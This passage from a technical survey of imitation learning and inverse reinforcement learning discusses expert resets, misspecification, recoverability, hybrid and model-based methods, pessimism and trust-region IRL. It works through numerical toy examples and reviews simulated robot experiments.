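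Counting the T steps that exhaustive search takes to reach each leaf moves the crossing point to 50 steps. The general bound also allows returns to vary in proportion to T, although no path in the tree earns more than 1. Using the smaller range, without counting the extra search steps, removes a factor of T² and moves the crossing to 43 steps. The unstated constants could move the crossing in either direction.

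The rate of growth still holds after these changes. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the guarantee by 2⁹, or 512, but squares the number of leaves. Swamy and colleagues claim an exponential speedup in this sense, and it applies to the worst case. If a standard algorithm already succeeds without exhaustive search, as in the small grid, the theorem does not establish how much expert resets would save.

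The bound also covers only interactions, not the computation needed to find a good policy in Π after the data is collected. Bagnell and colleagues note that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with two actions and linear policies, when no linear policy fits all the labels. In practice, researchers use standard classifiers or neural networks and accept an approximate answer, whose error becomes part of ε. The learner must also be able to start from the expert's states, which is easy in most simulators but often impossible with a physical robot.

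## Errors that remain when search stays near expert states

A learner that practises from the expert's states can do well in training and still miss most of the reward the expert gets. Training tests each decision in states that the expert reached, but in a real episode the learner must reach them itself. The problem arises even when the learner could in principle copy the expert exactly, because search is never perfect.

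### How a small training error becomes a large loss

Swamy and colleagues demonstrate this with the example of a cliff. The expert walks along the top for all T steps and receives a total reward of 0. Stepping off gives a reward of −1, as does each later step at the bottom, which has no way out. A learner that steps off at the start of a 100-step episode therefore receives a total reward of −100.

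Suppose the learner steps off the expert's path with probability 0.1 at the first step and otherwise copies the expert perfectly. Its expected loss is 10. NRMM, the single-policy method, starts each practice episode in an expert state from a random step. On average, only one episode in 100 begins at the first step, and the learner matches the expert in the other 99. A standard IRL algorithm begins every episode at the first step, so its episodes reflect the full expected loss.

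| Where practice starts | Average loss per practice episode | Training error per step | Guarantee | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert state from a random step | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 × 100² = 10 | 10 |
| Usual starting state | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 10 |

Both rows describe the same policy. Ordinary starts make its flaw show up in the training error but do not improve the policy itself. If each algorithm stopped training once its error fell to 0.001 per step, the standard algorithm would lose at most 0.1, whereas NRMM could lose 10. In a 1,000-step task with the same stopping rule, the standard algorithm would lose at most 1, but NRMM could return a policy that steps off the cliff every time.

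MMDP, which trains a separate policy for each step, has the same weakness. In the 100-step version, the first policy has an error of 0.1 and the other 99 have none, so the average is again 0.001. Checking each step's error would reveal the problem, but the guarantee uses the average.

Standard IRL has the advantage that its error grows only linearly, but the algorithm may need exponential search to reduce its training error.

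### What running the policy adds to cloning

Like MMDP, behavioral cloning can lose εT² in the worst case, but it needs no interaction with the environment. The argument for using MMDP instead depends on problems where an earlier decision can reduce the harm from a later mistake.

The three-row grid is one of them. If the learner's second-step policy mistakenly moves down with probability εT, cloning loses εT(T − 1), the 9.9 given earlier, while MMDP loses nothing.

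The difference comes from the length of MMDP's practice episodes. If each episode were cut to a single step, the algorithm would choose each policy without regard to the others, which Swamy and colleagues say is in effect what cloning does. With full episodes, MMDP can compare the first moves by their results. Staying in the centre earns 90.1 on average, and moving up earns 100.

MMDP trained its second-step policy only in the centre row, where the expert was. Practice episodes that start by moving up also test this policy in the top row. If it performed badly there, the learner could detect this and avoid moving up, but it would not improve the policy in the top row. On the cliff, running the policy does not protect the learner in this way, because the first decision is the dangerous one.

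### Mixing expert states with ordinary starts

Swamy and colleagues combine the two kinds of practice in FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets). With probability α, a practice episode starts in an expert state. Otherwise, the learner runs its own policy from the usual start. Setting α to 1 gives NRMM, and setting it to 0 gives something close to standard primal IRL. α can begin at 1 and decrease during training, so that the learner quickly finds a rough policy and then corrects the mistakes it makes from the usual start. A simpler option is to keep α at 0.5.

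The guarantee is that at least one of the policies produced in N rounds satisfies

J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ≤ min(ε̄T², ε_RL T).

Here ε̄ is the average training error from expert states, and ε_RL is the average error from ordinary starts:

ε_RL = (1/NT) Σᵢ max over f of [J(π_E, f) − J(πᵢ, f)].

If T is 100, ε̄ is 0.001 and ε_RL is 0.02, the two bounds are 10 and 2, so the guarantee is 2.

The formula supports mixing less than it appears to, because it takes the smaller of two bounds that were already available and does not show that training on the mixture makes either error small. A policy can do well from one kind of start and badly from the other while its average performance stays good. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that proving more is difficult, because the usual methods for relating performance on a mixture to performance on its parts give vacuous bounds for neural networks. They suggest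 training two reward models, one for each kind of start, and using the more pessimistic one.

FILTER's implementation also departs from the theory by improving the policy in every state of a practice episode, whereas the analysis covers only the first state. According to the paper, this could worsen the bounds by a factor of T. The case for FILTER rests mainly on experiments, in which it learned faster than standard IRL on most of the simulated tasks.

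### When the learner cannot do what the expert does

These bounds assume that the expert's policy belongs to Π, the set of policies available to the learner. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues study misspecification, the case where the expert's policy is outside Π. For example, a human driver can read hand gestures at a junction that a self-driving car may not recognise. Robots also have different joints and limb lengths from people. Even a robot of the same make and model as the demonstrator may move differently because of worn parts or manufacturing flaws.

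Misspecification undermines practice from expert states in two ways. First, the learner may be unable to reach those states. A humanoid robot could practise placing a basketball in the hoop from a position near the rim, but that practice is of little use if the robot can't jump that high. Second, the learner may reach an expert state but be unable to continue as the expert would. A robot arm might bring a peg close to a hole and then fail to insert it because it lacks a person's sense of touch.

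Errors in cloning need not compound in the analysis by Foster and colleagues, but that result assumes the learner can choose the expert's policy. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) constructed problems that violate this assumption. They compared the learner's episodes with the expert's using the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the best policy available to the learner is at distance ε², cloning with the logarithmic loss can choose one whose distance is at least proportional to ε²T, up to a constant limit, where T is the number of steps in an episode. With a best distance of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the clone's distance is on the order of 0.1.

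Rohatgi and colleagues also showed that the demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this growth, but the method that does so requires an impractical optimisation. Any method that adds up a loss over time steps can have an approximation factor that grows at least linearly with T. This also applies to the losses used by algorithms that consult the expert during training.

Consulting the expert can still help, however short the task, when the learner cannot represent the expert's behaviour. Suppose an expert driver passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but the learner can only draw its steering angle from a single bell curve. Cloning fits the curve to both choices, which centres it on the obstacle. A learner that checks its own choices against the expert's probabilities can settle on one side. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM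 Post-Training?* (2026) proves that such misspecification can favour this kind of online learning even in one-step episodes, where errors cannot compound. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes a related result, in which learning from fixed demonstrations unavoidably depends on how well they cover the relevant behaviour. Online learning can escape this dependence if the expert's scores for actions are aligned with the reward.

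An IRL learner usually has no expert to consult, so it has to discover by trial in the environment which of its unavoidable mistakes seriously hurt performance. Without further assumptions, this can again take exponential search.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues take the lower bound from Jia and colleagues' *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023). In this construction, every state at the final step has its own correct action, and the expert knows them all. The learner's set Π contains C policies, where C can be as large as 2^T, and one of them earns the full return of 1 by following a hidden sequence of actions. The learner can succeed by finding that sequence or by learning the correct actions for the exponentially many final states.

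The expert is little help in finding the sequence. Until the last two steps, it could still earn the full return after either action, so it rates both as perfect. To get within 0.25 of the best return, any algorithm needs a number of expert or simulator queries at least proportional to C. With 20 steps, C can exceed a million. The bound holds even if the learner knows the true reward and can ask the expert to rate any action in any state. An IRL learner has less information, so it can't have a general polynomial guarantee either.

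If the transitions are known, the demonstrations can still identify a good policy. STILE, a method from Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, finds the function of states and actions that best separates each pair of policies in the set Π. It then picks the policy whose averages on all these functions are closest to those of the demonstrations. The loss grows linearly with the effective length of the task, but STILE has to find a function for every pair, and a million policies form about 500 billion pairs.

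### How far the available policies fall short

Policy completeness is the assumption that Π always contains a policy that takes the best action now, whichever policy acts later. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues relax this assumption to get a practical guarantee. Their version measures how far Π falls short in the expert's states.

The definition uses the advantage A_f^π(s, a), which is the change in return under reward f from taking action a once in state s, compared with following π throughout. For a policy π and a reward f, the completeness error is

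E over s from ρ_E of [max over a of A_f^π(s, a)] − max over π′ in Π of E over s from ρ_E, a from π′ of [A_f^π(s, a)],

where ρ_E is the expert's visitation distribution. The first term is the average improvement available to someone who can choose the best action separately in every state. The second is the best average improvement that a single policy in Π can achieve. The reward-agnostic policy completeness error, ε_Π, is the largest difference for any π in Π and any f in F. The learner needs this worst case because both its policy and the proposed reward change during training.

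Suppose a police officer waves the car on in half of the recorded states and tells it to stop in the other half. The current policy chooses at random. The right action raises the expected return by 1 and the wrong action lowers it by 1. A driver who understands the gestures can gain 1 on average. A car that can't tell them apart must act the same way in both situations, so its average gain is 0. The completeness error for this policy and reward is 1.

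Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' algorithm, GUITAR (Guiding Imitaters with Arbitrary Resets), alternates gradual reward updates with PSDP, the backward search that trains one step's policy at a time. With unlimited demonstrations and expert resets, its average policy π̄ satisfies

J(π_E, r) − J(π̄, r) ≤ Tε_Π + T²ε + T√(ln|F|/N).

- **Tε_Π** is the cost of misspecification. It depends on the environment, the available policies and the candidate rewards, and more practice can't reduce it.
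- **T²ε** is the cost of imperfect policy search, where ε is PSDP's error. More practice reduces it, and an error of 1/T makes this term grow only linearly.
- **T√(ln|F|/N)** is the cost of choosing rewards gradually. It shrinks as the number of rounds N grows.

With 100 steps, ε_Π = 0.05, ε = 0.001, 1,000 candidate rewards and 10,000 rounds, the three terms are 5, 10 and about 2.6. Reducing ε to 0.0001 would lower the second term to 1 but leave the first at 5. It would also require roughly 100 times as much interaction if the amount grows with 1/ε², as in the guarantee for MMDP.

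Espinosa-Dice and colleagues conclude that GUITAR avoids compounding errors because the misspecification term is linear in T. This conclusion depends on ε_Π staying constant as the task gets longer. Unlike ε, which is an error per step, ε_Π is an amount of return and can be as large as T. If a misread gesture causes a crash that ruins the rest of the trip, ε_Π grows with T, and the misspecification term becomes quadratic.

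The measure can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose the only policy available in the three-row grid is the expert's own, so the learner matches the expert perfectly. Under a reward of 1 for the top row, 0.5 for the centre and 0 for the bottom, moving up once and then staying there would gain 24.75 on average across the 100 steps at which the move could happen. The learner has no policy that does this, so ε_Π is at least 24.75 and the bound is at least 2,475, in a task where no policy can earn more than 100. The bound is this loose because the proof replaces the expert's action with the best possible action, although the learner only has to compete with the expert. Efficient imitation therefore doesn't require a small completeness error, though a small one is enough.

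Other assumptions can make the problem tractable. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) cites work that achieves efficient online imitation when the learner can represent the expert's Q-values (the expert's expected returns after each action), even if it can't represent the expert's policy.

### Which states to search from

If the learner can't follow the expert, it is better to practise where the best policy it can actually carry out would go. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues define this policy as

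π* = the policy in Π that minimises max over f of [J(π_E, f) − J(π, f)].

Call this smallest worst-case gap Δ. The learner's shortfall in round i splits into two parts:

J(π_E, fᵢ) − J(πᵢ, fᵢ) = [J(π_E, fᵢ) − J(π*, fᵢ)] + [J(π*, fᵢ) − J(πᵢ, fᵢ)].

The first part is at most Δ by definition. If practice starts from the states π* visits, the second is at most εT², by the same step-by-step argument that showed PSDP competes with the expert. That argument applies because π* belongs to Π. The total is therefore at most Δ + εT², with no assumption about completeness. Starting from the expert's states doesn't give the same comparison with π*, because π* may rarely visit those states.

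The learner does not have π*'s states to start from, because finding π* is the problem it is trying to solve. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues suggest approximating those states with other recordings, such as play data or mediocre demonstrations from a robot with the same body. The expert's demonstrations still determine the reward, and the extra recordings only supply starting states. In simulated tasks, starting from these recorded states sped up learning compared with the alternatives. It can also be the only option. When the expert and learner had different limb lengths, the simulator could not place the learner in the expert's states without deforming its body.

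The quality of these recordings depends on how well they cover the states that π* visits. The coverage coefficient measures this as the largest ratio, over all states, of the share of time π* spends in a state to that state's share of the recordings. If π* spends 10% of its time in a corridor that makes up only 2% of the recordings, the coefficient is at least 5. It multiplies the misspecification term in GUITAR's bound, so even a large collection can be poor for practice if it misses an important part of the route.

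The formal result on extra recordings is less secure than the intuition behind it. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues only sketch the proof, which adds a penalty for the distance between the visitation distributions of the expert and π*. They argue that this penalty does not affect the comparison because it is the same with or without the extra recordings. But it is largest when the expert's states are out of reach, which is when alternative starting states matter most.

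### Whether a mistake can be repaired

How much a mistake costs depends on whether the learner can recover from it. Foster and colleagues use a recoverability parameter, μ, for the most return that the expert could lose by taking one wrong action and then carrying on as usual:

μ = max over states, actions and steps of [Q^E(s, π_E(s)) − Q^E(s, a)],

where Q^E is the return the expert can expect after an action. A small μ means that the expert can repair any single mistake cheaply.

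Demonstrations may not reveal μ. In the three-row grid, an expert that would climb straight back out of the bottom row loses 1 from a wrong move, so μ is 1. An expert that would stay there could lose 99. Both produce the same demonstrations, because neither enters the bottom row.

The parameter μ matters most for methods that can query the expert. DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, runs the learner's policy and asks the expert what it would do in the states the learner reached. For a deterministic expert whose policy is in Π, Foster and colleagues give a loss on the order of μT log|Π|/n after n labelled episodes. This loss is linear in T if μ stays constant and quadratic if μ grows linearly with T.

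Foster and colleagues counted whole labelled episodes when they concluded that such help can't generally improve on cloning. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labelled states. Their algorithm runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the episode and asks for the expert's action there. If each answer costs C times as much as one recorded state and action, their guarantee is better than the one for cloning when C is much smaller than R/μ, where R is the largest possible return. In a 100-step grid with μ = 1, asking has the better guarantee as long as an answer costs much less than 100 recorded actions. With μ = 99, asking has no clear advantage even if an answer costs the same as one recorded action. On several of four simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps, the method matched or beat cloning with half as many labelled states,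 though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

The case for asking an expert for feedback is stronger when that feedback is unreliable. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) finds that imitation from fixed, noisy demonstrations can depend exponentially on T, while an online learner that asks for feedback on its own behaviour depends only polynomially on T.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues concede that policy completeness does not capture recovery. Completeness measures possible improvements in the states the expert visits, but recovery depends on what happens in the states that the learner's mistakes lead to. If the learner on the cliff has every possible policy available, its completeness error is zero with or without a ladder that leads back up after one step at the bottom. But the expected loss from a 10% chance of stepping off at the start is 10 without the ladder and 0.2 with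 it.

They also leave open whether the expert's ability to recover is the right measure under misspecification. Jia and colleagues' construction gives a reason to doubt that it is. In their construction, the expert can recover from almost any early mistake, but this doesn't help a learner whose policies can't recover in the same way, and it even makes the expert's advice uninformative.

A more relevant measure would describe the learner's own ability to recover. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a measure to decide where a robot should explore. The paper starts from the premise that a cautious policy avoids states where its learned model of the environment is uncertain, so it never collects the data that would improve the model there. If a disturbance later pushes the robot into one of those states, the model is of little use for getting back.

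RECON trains a second policy only to gather data. This policy seeks states where several versions of the learned model disagree but from which the main policy should be able to return to expert-like behaviour. To estimate whether it can return, the algorithm simulates the main policy for five steps from the new state and checks how closely any of the last three steps resembles the expert's behaviour. In a 500-step episode, the second policy acts for 150 steps, spread over 15 short windows, and the main policy acts for the rest.

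In Chen and colleagues' experiments on locomotion, navigation and manipulation, RECON improved imitation and robustness for the same amount of interaction. But its estimate of recoverability uses only five steps, which may be too few to detect a slow recovery. The estimate also relies on the same model that the exploration is meant to improve. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can't return from a state, the exploring policy is unlikely to go there and correct the error.

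## Staying near the demonstrations without resetting the learner

To practise from the expert's states, the learner has to be placed in them. A simulator can do this by loading a saved state, but a robot learning a backflip would have to begin some attempts in midair. Wu and colleagues use this example to explain why resets are impractical for many real robots. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022) note in *Hybrid RL* that having a good set of starting states often amounts to having a detailed simulation. Without resets, every episode begins at the usual start, so the demonstrations have to guide the search in some other way.

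### Learning the dynamics from a teacher

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that demonstrations can replace deliberate exploration. They assumed that the learner already knows the reward and only has to learn the dynamics, meaning what each action does. E³, a leading algorithm for this problem, steers towards states where it can't yet predict the effects of its actions, until it has an accurate model of every state it can reach. On an autonomous helicopter, those states include crashes. Abbeel and Ng's first crash happened when a human pilot, who was exploring, moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges and the rotor head broke apart in flight.

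Their alternative has no exploration step:

1. Record a teacher performing the task many times.
2. Fit a model of the dynamics to all the data collected so far.
3. Find a policy that is close to optimal in the model.
4. Run that policy on the real system. Stop if it does about as well as the teacher. Otherwise, add the new data and go back to step 2.

The loop ends because every failure gives the learner useful data. The learner could have chosen the teacher's policy, so the policy it did choose must have scored at least as well under the model. The data from step 1 make the model accurate about the teacher. If the new policy then does clearly worse than the teacher, its score must have been too high, which means that it visits states where the model predicts badly. The failed run supplies data about those states, and this can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate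 everywhere that matters.

Abbeel and Ng proved that, with high probability, the final policy earns at most α less than the teacher. The number of rounds grows polynomially with T, 1/α and the numbers of states and actions. For continuous states, it grows polynomially with their dimension if the next state is a linear function of the action and of known features of the current state, plus random noise. Demonstrations from a bad teacher are enough if they pass through the states that a good policy has to visit.

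Polynomial growth can still mean very large numbers. For the three-row grid with 100 steps and an allowed loss of 10, the proof requires more than 3 trillion demonstrations. In the binary tree, the number of states is exponential in T, so the guarantee is no better than exhaustive search.

The learner still explores, but only by accident, when its failed policies take it to unfamiliar states. Abbeel and Ng expected such policies to be gentler than deliberate exploration, and reported that none of the dozens they had flown had deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth as the pilot did.

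### Covering one policy or all of them

In IRL the reward is unknown as well, and the learner has to compete with the expert under each proposed reward. Whether recordings contain enough information for this is a standard question in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset without any interaction. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, defines single-policy coverage as follows. For some policy π, there is a finite number C such that

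P_t(s, a) / μ_t(s, a) ≤ C for every state s, action a and step t.

Here P_t(s, a) is the probability that π is in state s and takes action a at step t, and μ_t(s, a) is the probability of the same pair in the data. This is the coverage coefficient from the previous section, extended from states to state-action pairs.

All-policy coverage is far more demanding because one C must work for every policy. In the 20-step tree, the shares of the 1,048,576 leaves in any dataset add up to 1, so at least one leaf has a share below one in a million. For the policy that ends there, C is over a million. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) uses this kind of tree to show that even the best possible dataset can have an exponentially large coefficient.

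Expert demonstrations give the expert's policy a coverage coefficient of 1, because they are samples of that policy. If half the data come from elsewhere, the coefficient is at most 2. The learner has to compete only with the expert, so the data don't need to cover any other policy. But coverage describes the process that produces the data, so a particular sample can still miss states the expert visits. For example, a set of 25 demonstrations will probably miss a state that the expert reaches once in 1,000 episodes.

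Coverage is also not sufficient. Suppose the learner estimates Q-values and its candidate functions are guaranteed to include the correct one for only a single policy. According to Che, no algorithm can then solve every problem with single-policy coverage from a polynomial amount of data. Each method below therefore needs more than coverage.

### Mixing expert data with the learner's own

Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep a store of past transitions, called a replay buffer, and fit Q-values to it. HyPE (Hybrid Policy Emulation), from Ren and colleagues, adds the expert's transitions to this store:

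1. Adjust the reward slightly so that it favours the expert over the current policy.
2. Run the current policy from the usual start. Store these episodes together with an equal number of demonstrations.
3. Score all the stored transitions with the current reward and fit Q-values to them.
4. Shift the policy towards actions with higher Q-values. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times before changing the reward again.

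The expert's transitions show the learner a good path that it might never find by itself. The learner's own transitions correct its mistakes, because if the Q-values overrate an action, the policy takes it and the worse-than-predicted result goes into the buffer.

Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, tested a similar method on a tree where a random action replaces the learner's chosen action with probability 20%. One action leads back up the tree, but the demonstrations show only perfect descents, so a cloned policy has no example of how to recover. The learner with expert transitions in its buffer returned to the expert's path and earned more reward.

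They also changed how the algorithm values the expert's states. The usual estimate assumes that the learner's current policy acts next, so it undervalues good states while that policy is still weak. Their estimate also accounts for the action the expert took next. Methods like this need recordings of the expert's actions, whereas resets can work with states alone.

The guarantee for HyPE assumes that steps 2 to 4 use Hy-Q, an algorithm from Song and colleagues. With M iterations of Hy-Q for each proposed reward and N rewards in total,

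J(π_E, r) − J(π̄, r) ≤ T² × O(1/√M) + T × Reg_f(N)/N.

If the hidden constant is 1, a 100-step task needs a million iterations per reward to bring the first term down to 10.

Hy-Q's guarantee needs data that cover a good policy, which the demonstrations provide. It also needs a reliable regression routine, Bellman completeness, and low bilinear rank.

Bellman completeness is a condition on the class of functions that the learner can use for its Q-values. Hy-Q fits these functions backwards from the last step. The target for each transition is its reward plus the highest estimated Q-value in the next state, so each fit depends on the one before. The class is complete if computing these targets exactly from any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class. Jiang and Xie explain that without this condition, a closely related method can diverge even with infinite data and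 a one-parameter class that contains the right answer. A larger neural network may not help, because each function it adds creates new targets that may lie outside the class. In IRL, the condition has to hold for every reward that the algorithm might propose.

Bilinear rank measures, roughly, how many independent ways the Q-values can be wrong in the states that different policies reach. If the rank is low, running a few policies reveals the errors that matter for all the others. According to *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the number of samples Hy-Q needs is polynomial in T and this rank, multiplied by the square of the coverage coefficient when that coefficient is above 1.

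The tree fails the rank condition. Suppose the learner considers one Q-function for each path that assigns 1 to actions on that path and 0 to all others. Each error appears only at its own leaf, so the rank is about as large as the number of leaves and the guarantee is useless. Hy-Q would still solve this problem immediately, because only one candidate fits the reward at the end of the demonstration.

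### Resetting inside a learned model

HyPER (Hybrid Policy Emulation with Resets), also from Ren and colleagues, brings back resets by moving the practice into a model of the environment. A learned model can start from any state, including the middle of a backflip. Each round has four steps:

1. Adjust the reward as in HyPE.
2. Run the current policy in the real environment.
3. Update the model so that it better predicts the next state, using a mixture of these episodes and the demonstrations.
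4. Train the policy inside the model, starting from the expert's states.

This algorithm is close to Abbeel and Ng's loop, except that it also has to infer the reward and it starts practice from expert states. Without those starts, finding a good policy in the model could still take computation exponential in T. The algorithm needs the real environment only to see how the current policy performs, so the trial and error of policy search requires no real interaction.

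The price is that errors in the model become errors in the policy:

J(π_E, r) − J(π̄, r) ≤ (ε_π + 2√ε_M) × T² + T × Reg_f(N)/N,

where ε_π is the average error of the policy search and ε_M is that of the model. In a 100-step task, a model error of one in a million contributes up to 20 to the loss. Reducing this to 2 would take an error of one in 100 million, because the bound depends on the square root.

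The model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. HyPER adapts an algorithm from *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023), where the bound multiplies the policy and model errors by the coverage coefficient of the policy the learner competes with. The demonstrations keep this coefficient small. The learner still needs its own episodes, because a model trained only on the expert's data could wrongly predict success for a policy that visits states the expert doesn't.

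Ren and colleagues recommend HyPER when the dynamics are easy to model, or when several tasks share them. A home robot could learn one model of a kitchen and use it for many chores.

### Low rewards and low value estimates

Adding expert data to the buffer does not always keep the learner near the expert. Wu and colleagues show this with the tree. Suppose the proposed reward is 1 at the expert's leaf and 0 elsewhere, and the learner estimates the value of each branch separately. After training on the demonstration, it correctly gives the left turn at the root a value of 1. It has no data about the right turn, and its neural network happens to give that turn a value of 1.3, so the learner turns right and reaches a leaf with no reward.

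This gives the learner information about only one leaf. The right half of a 20-step tree has 524,287 others, and the estimates for the paths to them may also be too high. Lowering the proposed reward further wouldn't help, because it is already low at all of these leaves and the learner can only find out that its actions lead there by trying them.

Giving every untried action the lowest possible value, here 0, does stop the search. The left turn then looks better at the root and at each later step, so the learner reaches the expert's leaf on its first attempt, after 20 interactions.

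Wu and colleagues say that a standard algorithm would have to try every path, but this depends on its initial estimates for untried actions. If these all happened to be 0, the algorithm would also turn left.

This approach is called pessimism. An offline learner can't test an action it has overrated, so it assumes the worst about whatever the data don't cover. Suppose the expert's route has an estimated reward between 0.78 and 0.82, based on many trips, and another route has an estimated reward between 0.35 and 1, based on only two. A learner that compares the lower ends chooses the expert's route. It would switch only to a route whose lower end was above 0.78, so if the intervals are correct, it can lose at most 0.04 compared with the expert. This limit doesn't depend on how uncertain the learner is about the other routes, which is why single-policy coverage can be enough.

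Wu and colleagues build this into IRL. The buffer starts with only the demonstrations. In each round, a pessimistic offline algorithm trains a policy on the buffer, using the current reward. The learner then runs the policy in the environment, adds the results to the buffer and updates the reward. One way to implement pessimism is to find Q-values that fit the recorded transitions but rate the learner's policy as low as possible relative to the recorded actions. Another is to train several Q-functions and combine their estimates cautiously.

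The new episodes, which include the learner's own mistakes, gradually outnumber the demonstrations. This raises the coverage coefficient, C, but does not necessarily weaken the guarantee. For a fixed reward, Jiang and Xie's bound on the loss is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the total number of transitions. If n_E of those transitions come from the expert, C is at most n/n_E, so C/n is at most 1/n_E however much other data the learner adds.

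A pessimistic learner may miss a large reward far from the demonstrations. This doesn't matter for matching the expert, who doesn't collect that reward either.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to the demonstrations may be the wrong approach when the learner can't do what the expert does. For example, if the expert steps over a low wall and the learner's legs are too short, the learner needs to walk around it. The demonstrations never show that detour, so pessimism gives it a low value. Wu and colleagues also give no bound on the number of interactions, and their evidence consists of the tree argument and simulated tasks.

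Ren and colleagues avoid explicit pessimism because it can be brittle in practice and computationally intractable in theory. HyPE instead lets the learner try an action whose value it has overestimated, then correct the estimate. This is reasonable when the learner can easily make many attempts and generalises well from each, but in the tree with separate estimates the learner could need hundreds of thousands of attempts.

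### Limiting each change to the policy

Some recent methods keep the search local by limiting how far the policy can move from its previous version, instead of keeping it close to the expert. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to avoid solving a full reinforcement learning problem for every reward. Their theory assumes that the current policy is the best one for the current reward, with a bonus for randomness as in maximum-entropy IRL. Each round then works as follows:

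1. Run the policy and train a classifier to estimate D, the logarithm of how much more often the expert takes each action in each state than the learner does.
2. Move the reward r part of the way towards D, giving (1 − ε)r + εβD, where ε is the step size and β a fixed scale.
3. Improve the policy for this new reward, but only within a set distance of the previous policy, called a trust region. Record η, which measures how strongly the limit held the policy back.
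4. Go back to the old reward and take a smaller step of size ε/(1 + η) in the same direction.

The policy from step 3 is only partly trained for the reward from step 2, but it is optimal for the corrected reward from step 4, because keeping the policy close to its previous version has the same effect as mixing the new reward with the old one. If ε is 0.2 and η is 3, the corrected step is 0.05. The next round again starts with a policy that is optimal for its reward.

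The theorem doesn't limit how much interaction this takes. If the only reward were at the expert's leaf in a 20-step tree, a learner that moved at random would find it about once in a million episodes, so a small update would almost always have no reward signal to follow. The classifier avoids this by scoring every step. At the root, the expert always turns left and a random learner does so half the time, so D is log 2 for turning left and very low for turning right. The learner can therefore start to improve before it reaches the expert's leaf. Here the demonstrations guide the search by way of the reward, without resets or expert transitions in the buffer.

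In practice, the classifier and the policy are approximate, so the guarantee does not fully hold. Diwan and colleagues also warn that training may fail to converge if the trust region is too large and can take prohibitively long if it is too small. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) applies the trust-region idea to the reward updates, also to make training more stable.

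Penalizing the learner for moving away from a cloned policy would keep it closer to the expert itself. Ren and colleagues note that this has worked well on many problems but can make the learner average different things the expert does.

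## How much search is saved in experiments

In theory, expert resets can reduce exploration exponentially in the worst case, but experiments are needed to measure how much practice demonstrations save on ordinary tasks. Most of these experiments use simulated robots, where researchers can count every step and place the robot in any position. The savings are often large, but they are hard to compare because the studies use different data, baselines and ways of counting.

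### How the robot tests work

Most of the tests use either a locomotion task or a maze task. In a locomotion task, the learner controls the joints of a simulated body and has to move forward. The bodies include the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker and HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, and the Humanoid. In a maze task, the Ant has to walk to a goal. An episode can last 1,000 steps.

In their locomotion experiments, Swamy et al. and Ren et al. used demonstrations from policies trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. Swamy et al. trained each expert for a million steps with the same algorithm and network size as the learner, so the learner can represent the expert's policy, as the theory assumes. A learner may not be able to represent a human demonstrator's policy.

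With 25 demonstrations from such an expert, cloning matches the expert without any practice, which leaves nothing for IRL to improve. Swamy and colleagues therefore made the locomotion tasks harder by having the simulator occasionally replace the learner's action with a random one. The demonstrations contain no such disturbances, so a clone has no examples of how to recover. Ren and colleagues did the same with 64 demonstrations. These tests show that practice helps a learner cope with added disturbances, but not how often cloning fails on unaltered tasks.

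The score in these tests is the policy's return under the true reward in the task it trained on, so a learner could get a perfect score with the wrong reward, as in the three-row grid. Nobody trained a new policy on the inferred reward in a changed environment. Wu and colleagues made their rewards depend only on states so that the environment's dynamics would not distort them, but they did not test those rewards elsewhere either. The studies also did not measure how the saving changes with task length, so they can't confirm that it grows exponentially.

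### Practice from expert states

Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER on three locomotion tasks and two versions of a large maze. FILTER starts a share α of its practice episodes in states the expert visited. They compared it with cloning and a standard IRL algorithm, running each method 10 times. FILTER found good policies significantly faster than standard IRL in four of the five environments. They reported learning curves but not the number of steps saved.

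The best value of α depended on the task. For locomotion, starting half the episodes in expert states worked better than starting all of them there. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a walking robot must also learn to get from its starting position to the expert's stride, for example by accelerating first. In the mazes, starting every episode in an expert state worked best, which they attribute to the difficulty of exploring a maze. Gradually reducing α during training, as the theory suggests, did no better on the locomotion tasks than keeping it at 0.5. Someone with a new task would have to guess α or use extra practice to find it.

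The learning curves also leave out the complete episodes, run from the usual start, that the algorithm needs to compare the learner with the expert. They count only the steps used to improve the policy. Swamy and colleagues collected four of these episodes after every 5,000 steps of practice, which adds 80% to the steps counted if each episode lasts 1,000 steps. They did the same for the standard algorithm to keep the comparison fair, but a standard algorithm could reuse its practice episodes instead. FILTER can't reuse episodes that start partway through.

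### Expert transitions and learned models

Ren and colleagues tested two methods that do not need resets in the real environment. HyPE mixes the expert's transitions with the learner's own when it trains the policy. HyPER trains the policy inside a learned model, starting from expert states. The tasks were Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker. Each method had 10 runs, except HyPER, which had five. The methods that do not learn a model ran for a million steps, and HyPER ran for 150,000.

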